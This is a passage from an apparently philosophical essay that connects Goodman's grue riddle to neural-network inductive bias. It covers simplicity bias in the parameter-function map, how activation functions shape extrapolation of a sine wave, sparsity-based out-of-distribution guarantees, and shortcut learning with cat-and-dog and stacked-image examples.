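Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, consider how the sample was drawn. They assume that every possible sample of a given size is equally likely, and that the objects' own properties would have been the same whichever objects had been drawn. Under these conditions, projecting green is reliable and projecting grue is not, because whether a stone is grue depends on whether anyone examined it, as in Jackson's test.

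If the second team defines z by subtracting a product built from whichever inputs it observes, z behaves like grue: had 4 not been among the observed inputs, the z value at 4 would have been different. But if the team fixed 4, 8 and 11 in advance, both codes are stable and the condition does not favour either. The first team can argue that, if f₂ were true, three random inputs would have had only a 1 in 969 chance of being exactly the three where y = x. The second team can make the same argument against f₁, using z = x.

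Random sampling is also a strong assumption. Before T, nobody can draw a sample that includes emeralds first observed after T. Aaronson considers the basic learning theorem's most serious drawback to be its assumption that the examples and the later tests come from the same source. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about how a network will handle an out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind that its training source almost never produces.

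## Boolean functions and a sine wave: what the architecture favours

The nineteen-input example counted every rival function equally. Neural networks favour some functions over others, because some correspond to far more settings of the weights. How uneven this is depends on the network's *architecture*: the number of units, the connections between them, and the *activation function*, the rule that turns a unit's weighted sum z into its output. So far this rule has been ReLU, max(0, z). Other activation functions favour different functions, and therefore different predictions for inputs outside the training set.

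### From weights to functions

A network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, can receive 2⁷ = 128 different combinations of inputs. If its output is also 0 or 1, its function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists, about 3 × 10³⁸. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied networks of this kind with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each. They checked that such a network can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions, so its size does not force it to compute a simple one.

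Each setting of the weights gives one function, and Valle Pérez and colleagues call this correspondence the *parameter-function map*. Many settings give the same function, since a slight change to one weight usually leaves all 128 outputs unchanged. The space of possible weights therefore divides into regions, one for each function, which can differ enormously in size.

A single unit with two binary inputs already shows this. Let it output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise, and draw w₁, w₂ and b evenly from the numbers between −1 and 1. There are sixteen functions of two binary inputs, so an even split would give each of them 3/48 of the draws. The actual shares, which one can work out by integration, are very different:

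| Function | Share of random draws |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 13/48 |
| Always 1 | 13/48 |
| Copy the first input | 2/48 |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 1/48 |
| 1 if exactly one input is 1 | 0 |

Nobody can do the integration for the networks with seven inputs, so Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights up to ten billion times and recorded how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, whereas if all 2¹²⁸ functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all draws. If the formula holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The results were nearly the same whether the weights were drawn from a bell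 curve or evenly from a fixed range.

The common functions were also simple by a separate measure. The ideal measure would be *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints the list of 128 outputs, but no computer can calculate it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which comes from a method for compressing files. The method reads the list from left to right and builds a dictionary of the patterns it finds, so a repetitive list needs only a small dictionary. All the functions with high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and with two measures of how easily a change of input changes the output, so the result did not depend on the choice of Lempel-Ziv complexity.

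A theorem about input-output maps in general had led them to expect this. Under certain conditions, which include that the map itself has a short description, the probability of an output f satisfies

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. This resembles the weights in Solomonoff induction, where each extra digit of program halves the weight. But the theorem doesn't prove that a given map has any bias, only that a bias, if there is one, must respect this limit. And since the limit is an upper one, a function can be simple and still be rare.

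Suppose someone draws random weights and keeps only the networks that fit a training set. If the training set contains 64 of the 128 inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions fit it, about 2 × 10¹⁹. Their relative probabilities are the same as before the selection, so functions with larger regions of weight space remain more likely. Unlike a learner that starts by giving every function equal probability, this procedure can do better than chance on the unseen inputs, provided random weights often produce the right function.

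### Does training follow the odds?

Engineers train networks by following the gradient, which might lead to functions that they would hardly ever find by drawing weights at random until some fit the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient training, in which each step uses a small random batch of examples.

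In their main experiment, they trained a network with two layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, from different random starting weights, and stopped each run as soon as the network classified all the training images correctly. After each run they recorded its answers on 100 further images, for which there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible sets of answers. Drawing weights at random would practically never produce a network that fits 10,000 images, so they estimated the results of random drawing with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

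The same few tens of functions, out of 10³⁰ possible ones, accounted for 90% of the probability under both gradient training and random sampling. Their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions found by both methods accounted for 97.7% of the gradient-trained networks and 99.96% of the random sample. The average error on the 100 images was 1.88% with gradient training and 1.61% with random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with images of clothing, film reviews and radar data. They concluded that the main bias is present before training begins, and that the training method, batch size and similar settings make smaller differences.

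This experiment is limited as a test of Goodman's riddle because it defines a function by its answers on 100 images from the same source as the training set. Two networks that give the same answers on those images count as one function, however much they differ elsewhere. The emerald network and its grue-like twin would also count as one function if all the test stones came from before T.

Later work has made the role of gradient training look larger, at least when data are scarce. Other researchers had drawn random weights until the network fitted up to 32 examples, and these networks did worse on new examples than gradient-trained ones. Another group used methods from physics and much more data, and found that random networks had little or no disadvantage. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied training sets between these sizes. Their networks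 had weights of only +1 or −1, and they estimated how many of all possible weight settings reach each level of accuracy on the training and test images. The figures below are for the smallest of their three networks, which sorted images into ten classes. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training set.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient |
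|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap generally shrank as the training set grew, but with a deeper network on the digits it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. The trend fits the close agreement found with 10,000 images in 2020, although those networks were of a different kind. With 30 images, gradient training clearly added a useful bias of its own.

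This addition is also provably necessary in one case. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. It proves that when the network is wide compared to its depth, most of the weight settings that fit the data do not generalize well, so drawing one at random fails where gradient descent can succeed. The architecture therefore only partly determines which fit is selected, and how much it determines depends on the amount of data and the network's shape.

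### Weakening the preference

A correlation between simple functions and good generalization could have some other cause. Testing this requires changing the preference for simplicity without changing the rest of the network. This is difficult with ReLU, because the preference barely changes with the size of the starting weights. For example, doubling all the weights in a ReLU network without biases makes the output larger but keeps its sign, so a network that outputs 0 or 1 according to the sign still computes the same function. The activation function tanh, by contrast, squeezes every z into the range from −1 to 1, so a unit responds almost in proportion to its input when the weights are small and acts like a switch when they are large. In a deep stack of switches, a small change in the input can grow from layer to layer until it reverses the output.

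Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used this property in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They returned to seven binary inputs, with tanh networks ten layers deep and 40 units wide, and drew the starting weights from a bell curve whose width they varied from 1 to 8. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on them, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each of several target functions.

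When the target was simple, the networks with width 1 made far fewer errors on the unseen inputs than those with width 8. Both did badly on very complex targets, where a preference for simple functions doesn't help. A hypothetical learner that picks uniformly at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target. At width 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, while at width 8 the functions it found were typically more complex.

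The wide starting weights didn't remove the preference for simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at width 8 the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Complex functions can still receive more probability in total, because there are vastly more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity receives about the same total probability, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues found at width 1. If each function's probability is instead proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the functions at level 100 are together 32 times as probable as those at level 50. With 2^(−0.5K) the ratio is about 34 million, even though each function at level 50 is still far more probable than each one at level 100.

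This explains why a moderate change in the starting weights had such a large effect. Mingard and colleagues also used it to predict what gradient training would find. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its share among random networks by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the training set. The predictions captured the main trends for several targets and sizes of training set. On larger networks that learned to classify digits and photographs, a wider spread of starting weights and more layers again led to more errors. When they deliberately mislabelled a quarter or half of the digits, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the networks with the stronger preference shrank.

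### A sine wave beyond its interval

The Boolean networks had only 128 possible inputs, and the test inputs were mixed in among the training ones. A number line allows a test closer to the emerald case, because one can train a network on one interval and test it on points far outside. Suppose the training set consists of points on the curve y = sin x for x between −5 and 5. A network with any common activation function can easily fit the curve well on this interval, but the activation function determines what the network predicts beyond it.

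For ReLU, one layer is enough to see the reason. Each unit contributes a·max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of its switching point x = −b/w and sloped on the other. The sum of these pieces is a line that bends only at switching points. There are finitely many units, so there is a last bend. To the right of it, all the units with positive w are on and all those with negative w are off, so the network's output is a straight line. To follow another crest of the wave, the network would need more units with switching points there, but no training example produces a gradient that would place them there.

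This argument doesn't establish where the last bend lies, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that it is usually close to the training range. They prove that in an idealized network, with one infinitely wide layer and infinitely small training steps, the output approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin, and the deviation in slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. In their experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the output outside the training range, whatever the depth, width, batch size or speed of training. Outside that range, the networks continued linear functions correctly if the training examples covered all directions, but they got squares, square roots and cosines wrong.

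Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove a matching result for tanh. A tanh unit levels off for large inputs, so a tanh network eventually gives a constant output. They propose an activation function they call *Snake*,

Snake(z) = z + sin²(az)/a,

where the number a controls how fast the wave repeats. All three kinds of network fitted the training points of a sine wave, but only the Snake network carried the wave on outside them, with the right frequency and a slightly wrong height.

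Two units are enough to compute sin x exactly. With a = 1, one unit receives x/2 + π/4 and the other x/2 − π/4, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. The linear terms differ by π/2, and by a standard identity the squared sines differ by sin x. A final bias of −π/2 removes the constant, so the network outputs sin x for every x. A network of ReLU units would need new bends for every period it had to follow.

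The table shows how far the networks' predictions diverge if each fits the wave exactly up to x = 5, after which the ReLU network continues at the slope it has reached and the tanh network levels off immediately. Real networks would follow this pattern less exactly.

| x | ReLU | tanh | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 10 | 0.46 | −0.96 | −0.54 |
| 20 | 3.30 | −0.96 | 0.91 |
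| 50 | 11.81 | −0.96 | −0.26 |

All three are rival functions in the strict sense. A new test example between −5 and 5 cannot distinguish them, just as another emerald from before T cannot distinguish green from grue. An engineer who compares activation functions by ordinary test scores may therefore miss the difference. When Ziyin and colleagues replaced ReLU with Snake in a photograph classifier with ten million weights, its accuracy was about the same.

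Xu and colleagues tried tanh, cosine and squaring as activation functions and found that networks extrapolate well when the activation resembles the target. However, a network with two layers of squaring units continued a parabola, while one with four layers did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Plain sine or cosine units are hard to train because their output rises and falls without end, so the gradient can lead to any of many poor solutions. Ziyin and colleagues added the linear term z to Snake to avoid this.

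Nothing in the training points shows that the wave continues. Ziyin and colleagues also fitted the weekly temperatures on Minamitorishima, an island south of Tokyo, and found that ReLU and tanh networks made no meaningful forecast. Astronomy gives us a good reason to expect a periodic function there, because the seasons depend on the Earth's orbit, and the designer uses that reason when choosing the activation function.

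### The architecture as a vocabulary

In the nineteen-input example, changing the code made the short formula long and the long one short. Replacing ReLU with Snake has a similar effect. Two Snake units can produce a wave that never ends, which a ReLU network can only build one bend at a time. A function that bends once and is straight on both sides takes only a few ReLU units, but a Snake network has to approximate the corner with many waves. One could therefore compare the activation function to a language, since the choice of activation function affects which functions are simple for the network to express.

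In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) give this idea broad support. They drew random weights for many architectures, computed the output over a grid of inputs, and measured its complexity in three ways: its share of high frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. ReLU networks produced simple functions at every depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. Two other common components lowered complexity or kept it stable: connections that let a signal bypass a layer, and layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard range. Multiplying internal signals with one another raised complexity, and network width made no difference.

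They also built a network that isn't biased toward any frequency. It adds up waves of fixed frequencies and can adjust only their heights and positions. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it to fit the examples, but it is practically useless on anything else. It comes close to the learner that gives all functions equal weight. Its failure shows that gradient descent doesn't by itself produce a useful bias.

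The preferences of random networks carried over to trained ones. In one task, the network received a list of whole numbers and had to decide whether their sum, divided by M, left a remainder of at most M/2. The smaller M is, the more often the right answer changes as the sum grows. Teney and colleagues used M = 10, 7 and 4. ReLU networks succeeded only with M = 10. With 7 and 4, they learned the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions when a multiplier in front of the activation had the right value, and the best value rose as M fell. Others failed at every setting, so a suitable level of complexity was not enough. The kind of pattern also mattered, and a single number for complexity does not capture that.

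Architecture differs from a language in Goodman's sense in at least two ways. First, "green" and "grue" can each be defined in terms of the other, so both communities can state both hypotheses. ReLU and Snake networks are interchangeable in this sense on a bounded interval, where either can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired with enough units. Over the whole line they are not, because no finite ReLU network can follow a sine wave indefinitely. Aaronson allowed for this exception, in which one language can express something the other can't.

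Second, a language only determines which hypotheses are short, while the parameter-function map also depends on how the weights are drawn, as the tanh networks with wide starting weights showed. Teney and colleagues compare this to describing points on a plane by two coordinates or by an angle and a distance. Both systems cover the same points, but sampling evenly in one spreads the points differently from sampling evenly in the other.

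The starting weights don't explain everything either. Teney and colleagues started gradient training from weights that already encoded a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple ones, and training did not end at a complex solution. They conclude that the architecture is a common cause of the complexity of random networks and of trained ones. The activation function thus partly determines which generalisation a network favours, as vocabulary does in Goodman's story. For Goodman, though, a basic word for a property isn't enough to make it projectible, since the grue-speakers have a basic word for grue. He relied on the record of past projections, which a network with random weights lacks.

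Such a record may exist among the people who design networks. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the activation function itself. They represented it as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines, and repeatedly trained fresh networks with it, moving the points to improve accuracy on examples held out from training. For image classification, a search that began from ReLU ended at a slightly smoothed version of it, almost the same as one already in wide use. Teney and colleagues infer that researchers had reached this choice by trial and error, largely on image tasks, and that its success on those tasks is therefore not a coincidence.

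This looks like entrenchment in an engineering community, where ReLU is the common choice because people used it before and it worked. But a search that started from a flat line ended at a wave-like function unlike any common activation, and that function classified the images as well as ReLU did. ReLU's success is real but not unique to it. If the early researchers had started somewhere else, they might have settled on a different function that did equally well on the same images.

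An activation function can also carry a bias from one task to another. Teney and colleagues learned a separate activation for each of 22 small arithmetic tasks and tried each one on all the other tasks, where it often helped. A single activation learned on all 22 tasks together reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU. They measured that accuracy on the same tasks they had used to learn the activation, so the tests of each activation on other tasks are better evidence that a learned bias can help with a new task. For addition with a remainder, where the right answers repeat in cycles, the search found activations shaped like sine waves.

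### Is "simple" only a name for what networks favour?

One objection is that these findings are trivial, because if "simple" means "common among random networks", random networks are mostly simple by definition. Ebtekar and colleagues make this objection precise. For any set of probabilities, one can design a code that gives a function with probability p a codeword of about log₂(1/p) digits. More probable functions then have shorter codewords, so every bias is a bias towards simplicity in some language. They conclude that the word "simplicity" seems to cover any preference we might have.

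The experiments avoid this triviality because they use measures defined without reference to networks. Lempel-Ziv complexity comes from file compression, and frequencies and polynomial orders are older. The claim that random networks are simple by these measures could therefore be false, and it is false for some architectures. For example, networks with sine activations and large weights are complex by the same measures by which ReLU networks are simple. The claim also led to correct predictions about trained networks, such as the shift in the best multiplier when M changed.

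Pakman and colleagues make a related complaint about the rival claim that good solutions occupy most of the weight space. They call it "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation, because the training set alone does not determine which solutions are good. They prefer to speak of simplicity, which they regard as a well-defined property of the probabilities over functions. But simplicity also needs a measure independent of those probabilities, or the objection from Ebtekar and colleagues would apply to it in full.

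Measures of simplicity can disagree, and they disagree sharply about parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of the seven inputs are 1. Parity has a short description and a short program, but changing any one input always changes the output, which makes it as sensitive as a function can be. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) uses another measure on which parity is complex. If we write the inputs as +1 and −1, every Boolean function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and a function is simple on this measure if most of its weight falls on products of few inputs. Parity is a single product of all seven. The exact form of the preference for simple functions depends on the architecture, and networks built around neighbouring inputs favour products of neighbours.

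In practice parity is hard for networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes learning a parity over k of the inputs, without knowing which k, as a standard hard case for gradient-based training. It also reports that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, prefer simple functions so strongly that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy data sets. So it would be more accurate to say that common architectures favour functions whose output changes rarely as the input varies, rather than short programs as such, though many functions with short programs also behave this way.

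Even the independent measures depend on a human choice, which for Lempel-Ziv complexity is the order of the 128 inputs. In the usual counting order, the function that copies the first input bit is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses very well. Shuffling the list turns the same function into an irregular string. Random networks would still produce it just as often, so the correlation between frequency and compressibility would be much weaker. The correlation is therefore evidence that these networks tend to produce functions that look regular to people who list inputs in counting order, but not that those functions are simple in every language.

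The bias towards these functions does not explain why they should also be the right ones. Mingard and colleagues suggest that, since networks succeed in so many sciences, their bias must reflect something deep about the structure of nature. This is a reasonable inference from a long record of success, but the record covers the problems people have chosen to work on, and even these include exceptions. Teney and colleagues tested 16 data sets in table form, where a small change such as a different day of the week can change the right answer abruptly. Ordinary ReLU networks often did worse there than decision trees, an older method that splits the data by yes-or-no questions. Learned activation functions with sharper jumps closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between tables, and ReLU was already close to it for some.

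## A cat-and-dog classifier and one red pixel: choosing between two cues

Suppose engineers train a network to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if that pixel is red and 1 if it is not. The engineers want the network to compute x, but x ⊕ y fits the training set just as well, where ⊕ (exclusive or, or XOR) gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network that computes x ⊕ y correctly labels every photograph in which the pixel is red, but if the pixel is yellow, it labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats.

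Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) use this example to restate Goodman's riddle in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Nobody seriously expects a working image classifier to fail in this way, although a network can represent both functions about equally easily. The basic learning theorem can't explain why we don't expect this failure, since it covers only test examples from the same source as the training data, and that source never produced a yellow corner. Aaronson and colleagues propose that Occam's razor favours *sparse* hypotheses, which depend on few features of the input.

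Their model of grue describes each stone by the time t and its "emeraldness" e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The output is 1 for green and 0 for blue. The ordinary hypothesis, that emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, is

green(t, e) = e.

The rival hypothesis, that emeralds are grue and sapphires are bleen, is

grue(t, e) = e if t < T, and 1 − e otherwise.

A function is *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k of the n input features. The green hypothesis is 1-sparse because it depends only on color, whereas the grue hypothesis depends on both color and time.

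### What sparsity guarantees

The main theorem concerns a true function f and a learned function h, both k-sparse. It measures the flexibility of a class of functions by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels. Let d be the VC dimension of the functions the learner considers on any k features, and let C be a constant. Suppose h fits

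m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, h has an error rate of at most ε on every test distribution in which the features that f or h uses are distributed jointly as they were in training. All other features may change in any way. The term k log n is the price of not knowing beforehand which features matter, and it is low, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

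The proof is short. How often f and h disagree depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. Those features have the same distribution in training and testing, so the error rate is the same in both. The ordinary theorem bounds the error rate in training, so the same bound holds in testing.

The condition has to cover the features that h depends on as well as those that f depends on. Suppose f is x₁, while x₂ is 0 throughout training and 1 throughout testing. Then h = x₁ ⊕ x₂ fits every training example and gets every test example wrong, even if the distribution of x₁ never changes. In the photographs, the guarantee therefore still holds after the corner turns yellow for a network that has learned x, but not for one that has learned x ⊕ y.

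This doesn't yet favour green as a prediction about emeralds. If the grue hypothesis is true, then f uses time as a feature, and the guarantee for the green hypothesis ends at T. The theorem supports projecting green past T only if the true colour does not depend on time. Goodman's opponent disputes that, so assuming that the truth is 1-sparse in t and e rules out the opponent's view in advance.

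### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea by using American census data from 2024 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained models on four fifths of a sample of 81,451 people in California, used the rest for validation, and then tested the models on 58,797 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the features used in the standard version of the task.

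They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability. They added a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero, so a stronger penalty gives a sparser model. The figures are averages over five random splits of the Californian data, and errors in the two income classes count equally.

| Features with nonzero weight | Accuracy, California (validation) | Accuracy, Texas |
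|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with about 102 and about 702 features differ by 0.1 points in their Californian scores and by 9.5 points in their Texan scores. They were hard to tell apart on the validation examples.

Sparsity and weight size both vary down the table, because a weaker penalty keeps more features and also lets their weights grow. Between the two weakest penalties, the average number of features rose only from 700.6 to 701.8, but accuracy in Texas fell from 79.0% to 77.3%. An engineer who chose the setting with the best Californian score would have used about 449 features and lost only 0.6 points in Texas. Aaronson and colleagues describe the result as an association. They compared the two states one column at a time, whereas the theorem concerns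 the joint distribution of the features that f and h use, and they do not know which features the true function uses.

### Recoding emeraldness

Goodman's reply to Carnap works against sparsity too. Define a new feature

e′ = e ⊕ [t ≥ T],

where [t ≥ T] is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. The new feature is 1 for emeralds before T and for sapphires afterwards. Describing stones by t and e′ loses no information, because e = e′ ⊕ [t ≥ T]. But the two hypotheses change places:

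| Hypothesis | In terms of t and e | In terms of t and e′ |
|---|---|---|
| Emeralds green, sapphires blue | e | e′ ⊕ [t ≥ T] |
| Emeralds grue, sapphires bleen | e ⊕ [t ≥ T] | e′ |

Before T, e and e′ are equal, so the recoding leaves the training data unchanged, as with the y and z codes. A learner that prefers 1-sparse functions will copy the second feature, which gives the green hypothesis if that feature is e and the grue hypothesis if it is e′. The theorem holds in both descriptions, but the assumption that the truth is sparse means something different in each.

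The condition on distributions gives only a weak reason to prefer e to e′. Suppose 70% of stones are emeralds both before and after T. Then e keeps its distribution, while e′ is 1 for 70% of stones before T and 30% afterwards, so the theorem no longer applies to someone who projects e′. But Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for distributions that match only in part, and in this case it requires only a little more than 7/3 times as many examples. If half the stones are emeralds, e′ keeps its distribution too, and the difference disappears.

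Aaronson and colleagues recognize that the choice of features can be arbitrary. Suppose a data set records u = t + e and v = t − e instead of t and e. The green hypothesis then depends on both features, although it uses only one combination of them, (u − v)/2 = e. To cover such cases, they define a *k-subspace junta* as a function f(x) = g(Wx) that depends only on k weighted sums of the features. The matrix W holds the weights, and g turns the k sums into a label. The corresponding theorem requires the training and test distributions to agree on the sums that f and h use. Rotating the features, or applying any other reversible linear transformation to them, changes W but not k.

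Replacing e with e′ is not a mixture of this kind, because no weighted sum of t and e equals e′. Raising e from 0 to 1 changes a weighted sum by the same amount at every time, but it raises e′ by 1 before T and lowers it by 1 afterwards. In terms of t and e′, the grue hypothesis is a 1-subspace junta with the simplest possible g, whereas the green hypothesis needs both features or a very irregular g.

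The theory has to restrict g. If days are whole numbers, both features can be recovered from the sum t + e/2, so a jagged enough g could compute either hypothesis from it. Aaronson and colleagues show that if g is an endless square wave, the class has infinite VC dimension and the theorem provides no guarantee. They obtain useful bounds when g combines a fixed number of polynomial conditions, which covers ReLU classifiers.

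If the definition were widened to allow every reversible recoding, including the one at T, each hypothesis would depend on a single feature, e or e′, and sparsity would favour neither. Scorzato's quantity Ξ raises the same difficulty because it allows any theory to be shortened to "Ξ = 0".

### Which features are distinguished?

Aaronson and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that a learner perceives the world through distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound. The assumption is reasonable for the red pixel. An ordinary camera has a separate sensor for each pixel but none for "red if the animal is a cat and yellow if it is a dog", and its makers designed it without any hypothesis about cats.

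A 2015 thought experiment suggests what could make a feature distinguished. In it, a planet has several small green suns that are always visible and a large blue sun that rises and sets. Emeralds there glow green at all times and sapphires glow blue. Diamonds glow green while the blue sun is down and blue while it is up, so the inhabitants find it useful to describe diamonds with a word like "grue". They can recognize some grue things without a clock, for example by testing whether a stone is as hard as a diamond. On a planet with a large green sun and small blue ones, a word like "bleen" would be natural instead.

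This grue follows a daily cycle, unlike Goodman's, but the comparison with Earth still applies. On Earth a person can learn the colour of a stone in a lit basement without knowing the time, and can read a clock without seeing the stone. Hardly anyone can ever know that a stone is "currently grue" without knowing its colour or the time. By this test e is distinguished and e′ is not, since a jeweller can identify an emerald without a calendar. But the test depends on the surroundings, which people could change. If someone hid every stone in a box, smashed the clocks and put up instruments that detected only "currently bleen", that property would become the easy one to learn.

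This makes the premise an empirical claim about instruments and surroundings, as in Scorzato's proposal. It also reintroduces entrenchment. The 711 columns of the income test record answers to questions about age, occupation and marital status, which officials put on a form because people had long found them informative. A model that is sparse in those columns uses a vocabulary that people selected through earlier projections. I think this is a good reason to trust it more than a model that is sparse in arbitrary columns, but the reason comes from the columns' history, not the theorem.

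### When the sparser cue is the unintended one

In the cat-and-dog example, the network has to compute x from thousands of pixel values rather than receiving it as an input feature. If we change the training set so that the corner pixel is red in every cat photograph and yellow in every dog photograph, sparsity favours the rule "look at the corner". That rule is 1-sparse, whereas recognizing the animal takes a large part of the image.

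Shah, Tamuly and colleagues ran an experiment much like this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They stacked a handwritten digit on a small colour photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks learned the task perfectly. The researchers then replaced the photograph in each test image with a random car or truck, and the predictions barely changed. When they randomized the digit instead, accuracy fell to chance. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

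The second group of experiments used points with many coordinates, each of which could predict the label without the others. A single threshold separated the classes along one coordinate. The classes alternated in five bands along each of the others, which takes four thresholds. Shah and colleagues define simplicity by this count, which is the number of straight pieces in the boundary. The networks relied only on the simple coordinate, even when there were 249 banded ones. The number of thresholds explains this choice, but sparsity does not, because every rule that uses just one coordinate is 1-sparse. Shah and colleagues also rotated the data before training, so the networks had to find the simple direction among mixed features.

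The preference can reduce accuracy even on the training distribution. In another data set, the simple coordinate could classify only 95% of points correctly, while each banded coordinate could classify them all. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on new points. They reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed that coordinate. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a preference for a shortcut in a task built on XOR.

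Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, connect such preferences to the network's state before training. They made images of objects with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and tested how well a simple linear classifier could read each property from a network's internal activity. In untrained networks, colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images where two properties each predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. The less favoured property sometimes became harder to read than it had been before training. A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), reports that the order in which networks learn features also affects how they represent those features.

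These results show which cue particular networks prefer, but they do not show that the preferred cue is wrong. Nothing in the training set of stacked images makes the car a better basis for the label than the zero. The experimenters decided which half counted, just as a speaker of English decides that "green" does not mean grue. The preference also isn't always total. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the highest-ranked components of what networks learn from the same stacked images and finds that the networks do pick up the photograph half.

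More data may change which cue a network chooses, but only if the cues sometimes disagree. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, which minimizes the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the labels given the hypothesis. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the complex rule gives a shorter total after about 3,400 examples. Marty and colleagues found that networks on a partly artificial benchmark moved from simple shortcuts to complex features along the same path as an ideal compressor. If the shortcut is always right in training, it has no errors to correct and the complex rule's total stays longer, so a million more photographs of red-cornered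 cats and yellow-cornered dogs would not help.

### Training predictors to disagree

If training leads a network to the simplest cue, engineers can train a second network and stop it from following the same rule. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) do this in *Agree to Disagree* with a method called D-BAT. They train one network in the ordinary way, then train a second that must fit the same labelled examples but contradict the first on unlabelled images of a different kind.

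They prove for a small case that this finds a new cue. Colour C and shape S are each 0 or 1. Both equal the label throughout training, but they always differ in the unlabelled inputs. If the original network predicts C, its partner must also predict C on the training inputs, where C equals S. On the unlabelled inputs the partner must predict 1 − C, which equals S there, so it predicts S on both sets.

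With only four possible inputs, the shape rule is the same function as "follow colour on inputs like the training ones and reverse it elsewhere", a grue-like twin of the colour rule. On real images, the shape rule and the twin can give different answers. If the unlabelled images look clearly different from the training images, a network can detect the difference and reverse its answers without using shape. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning a new feature.

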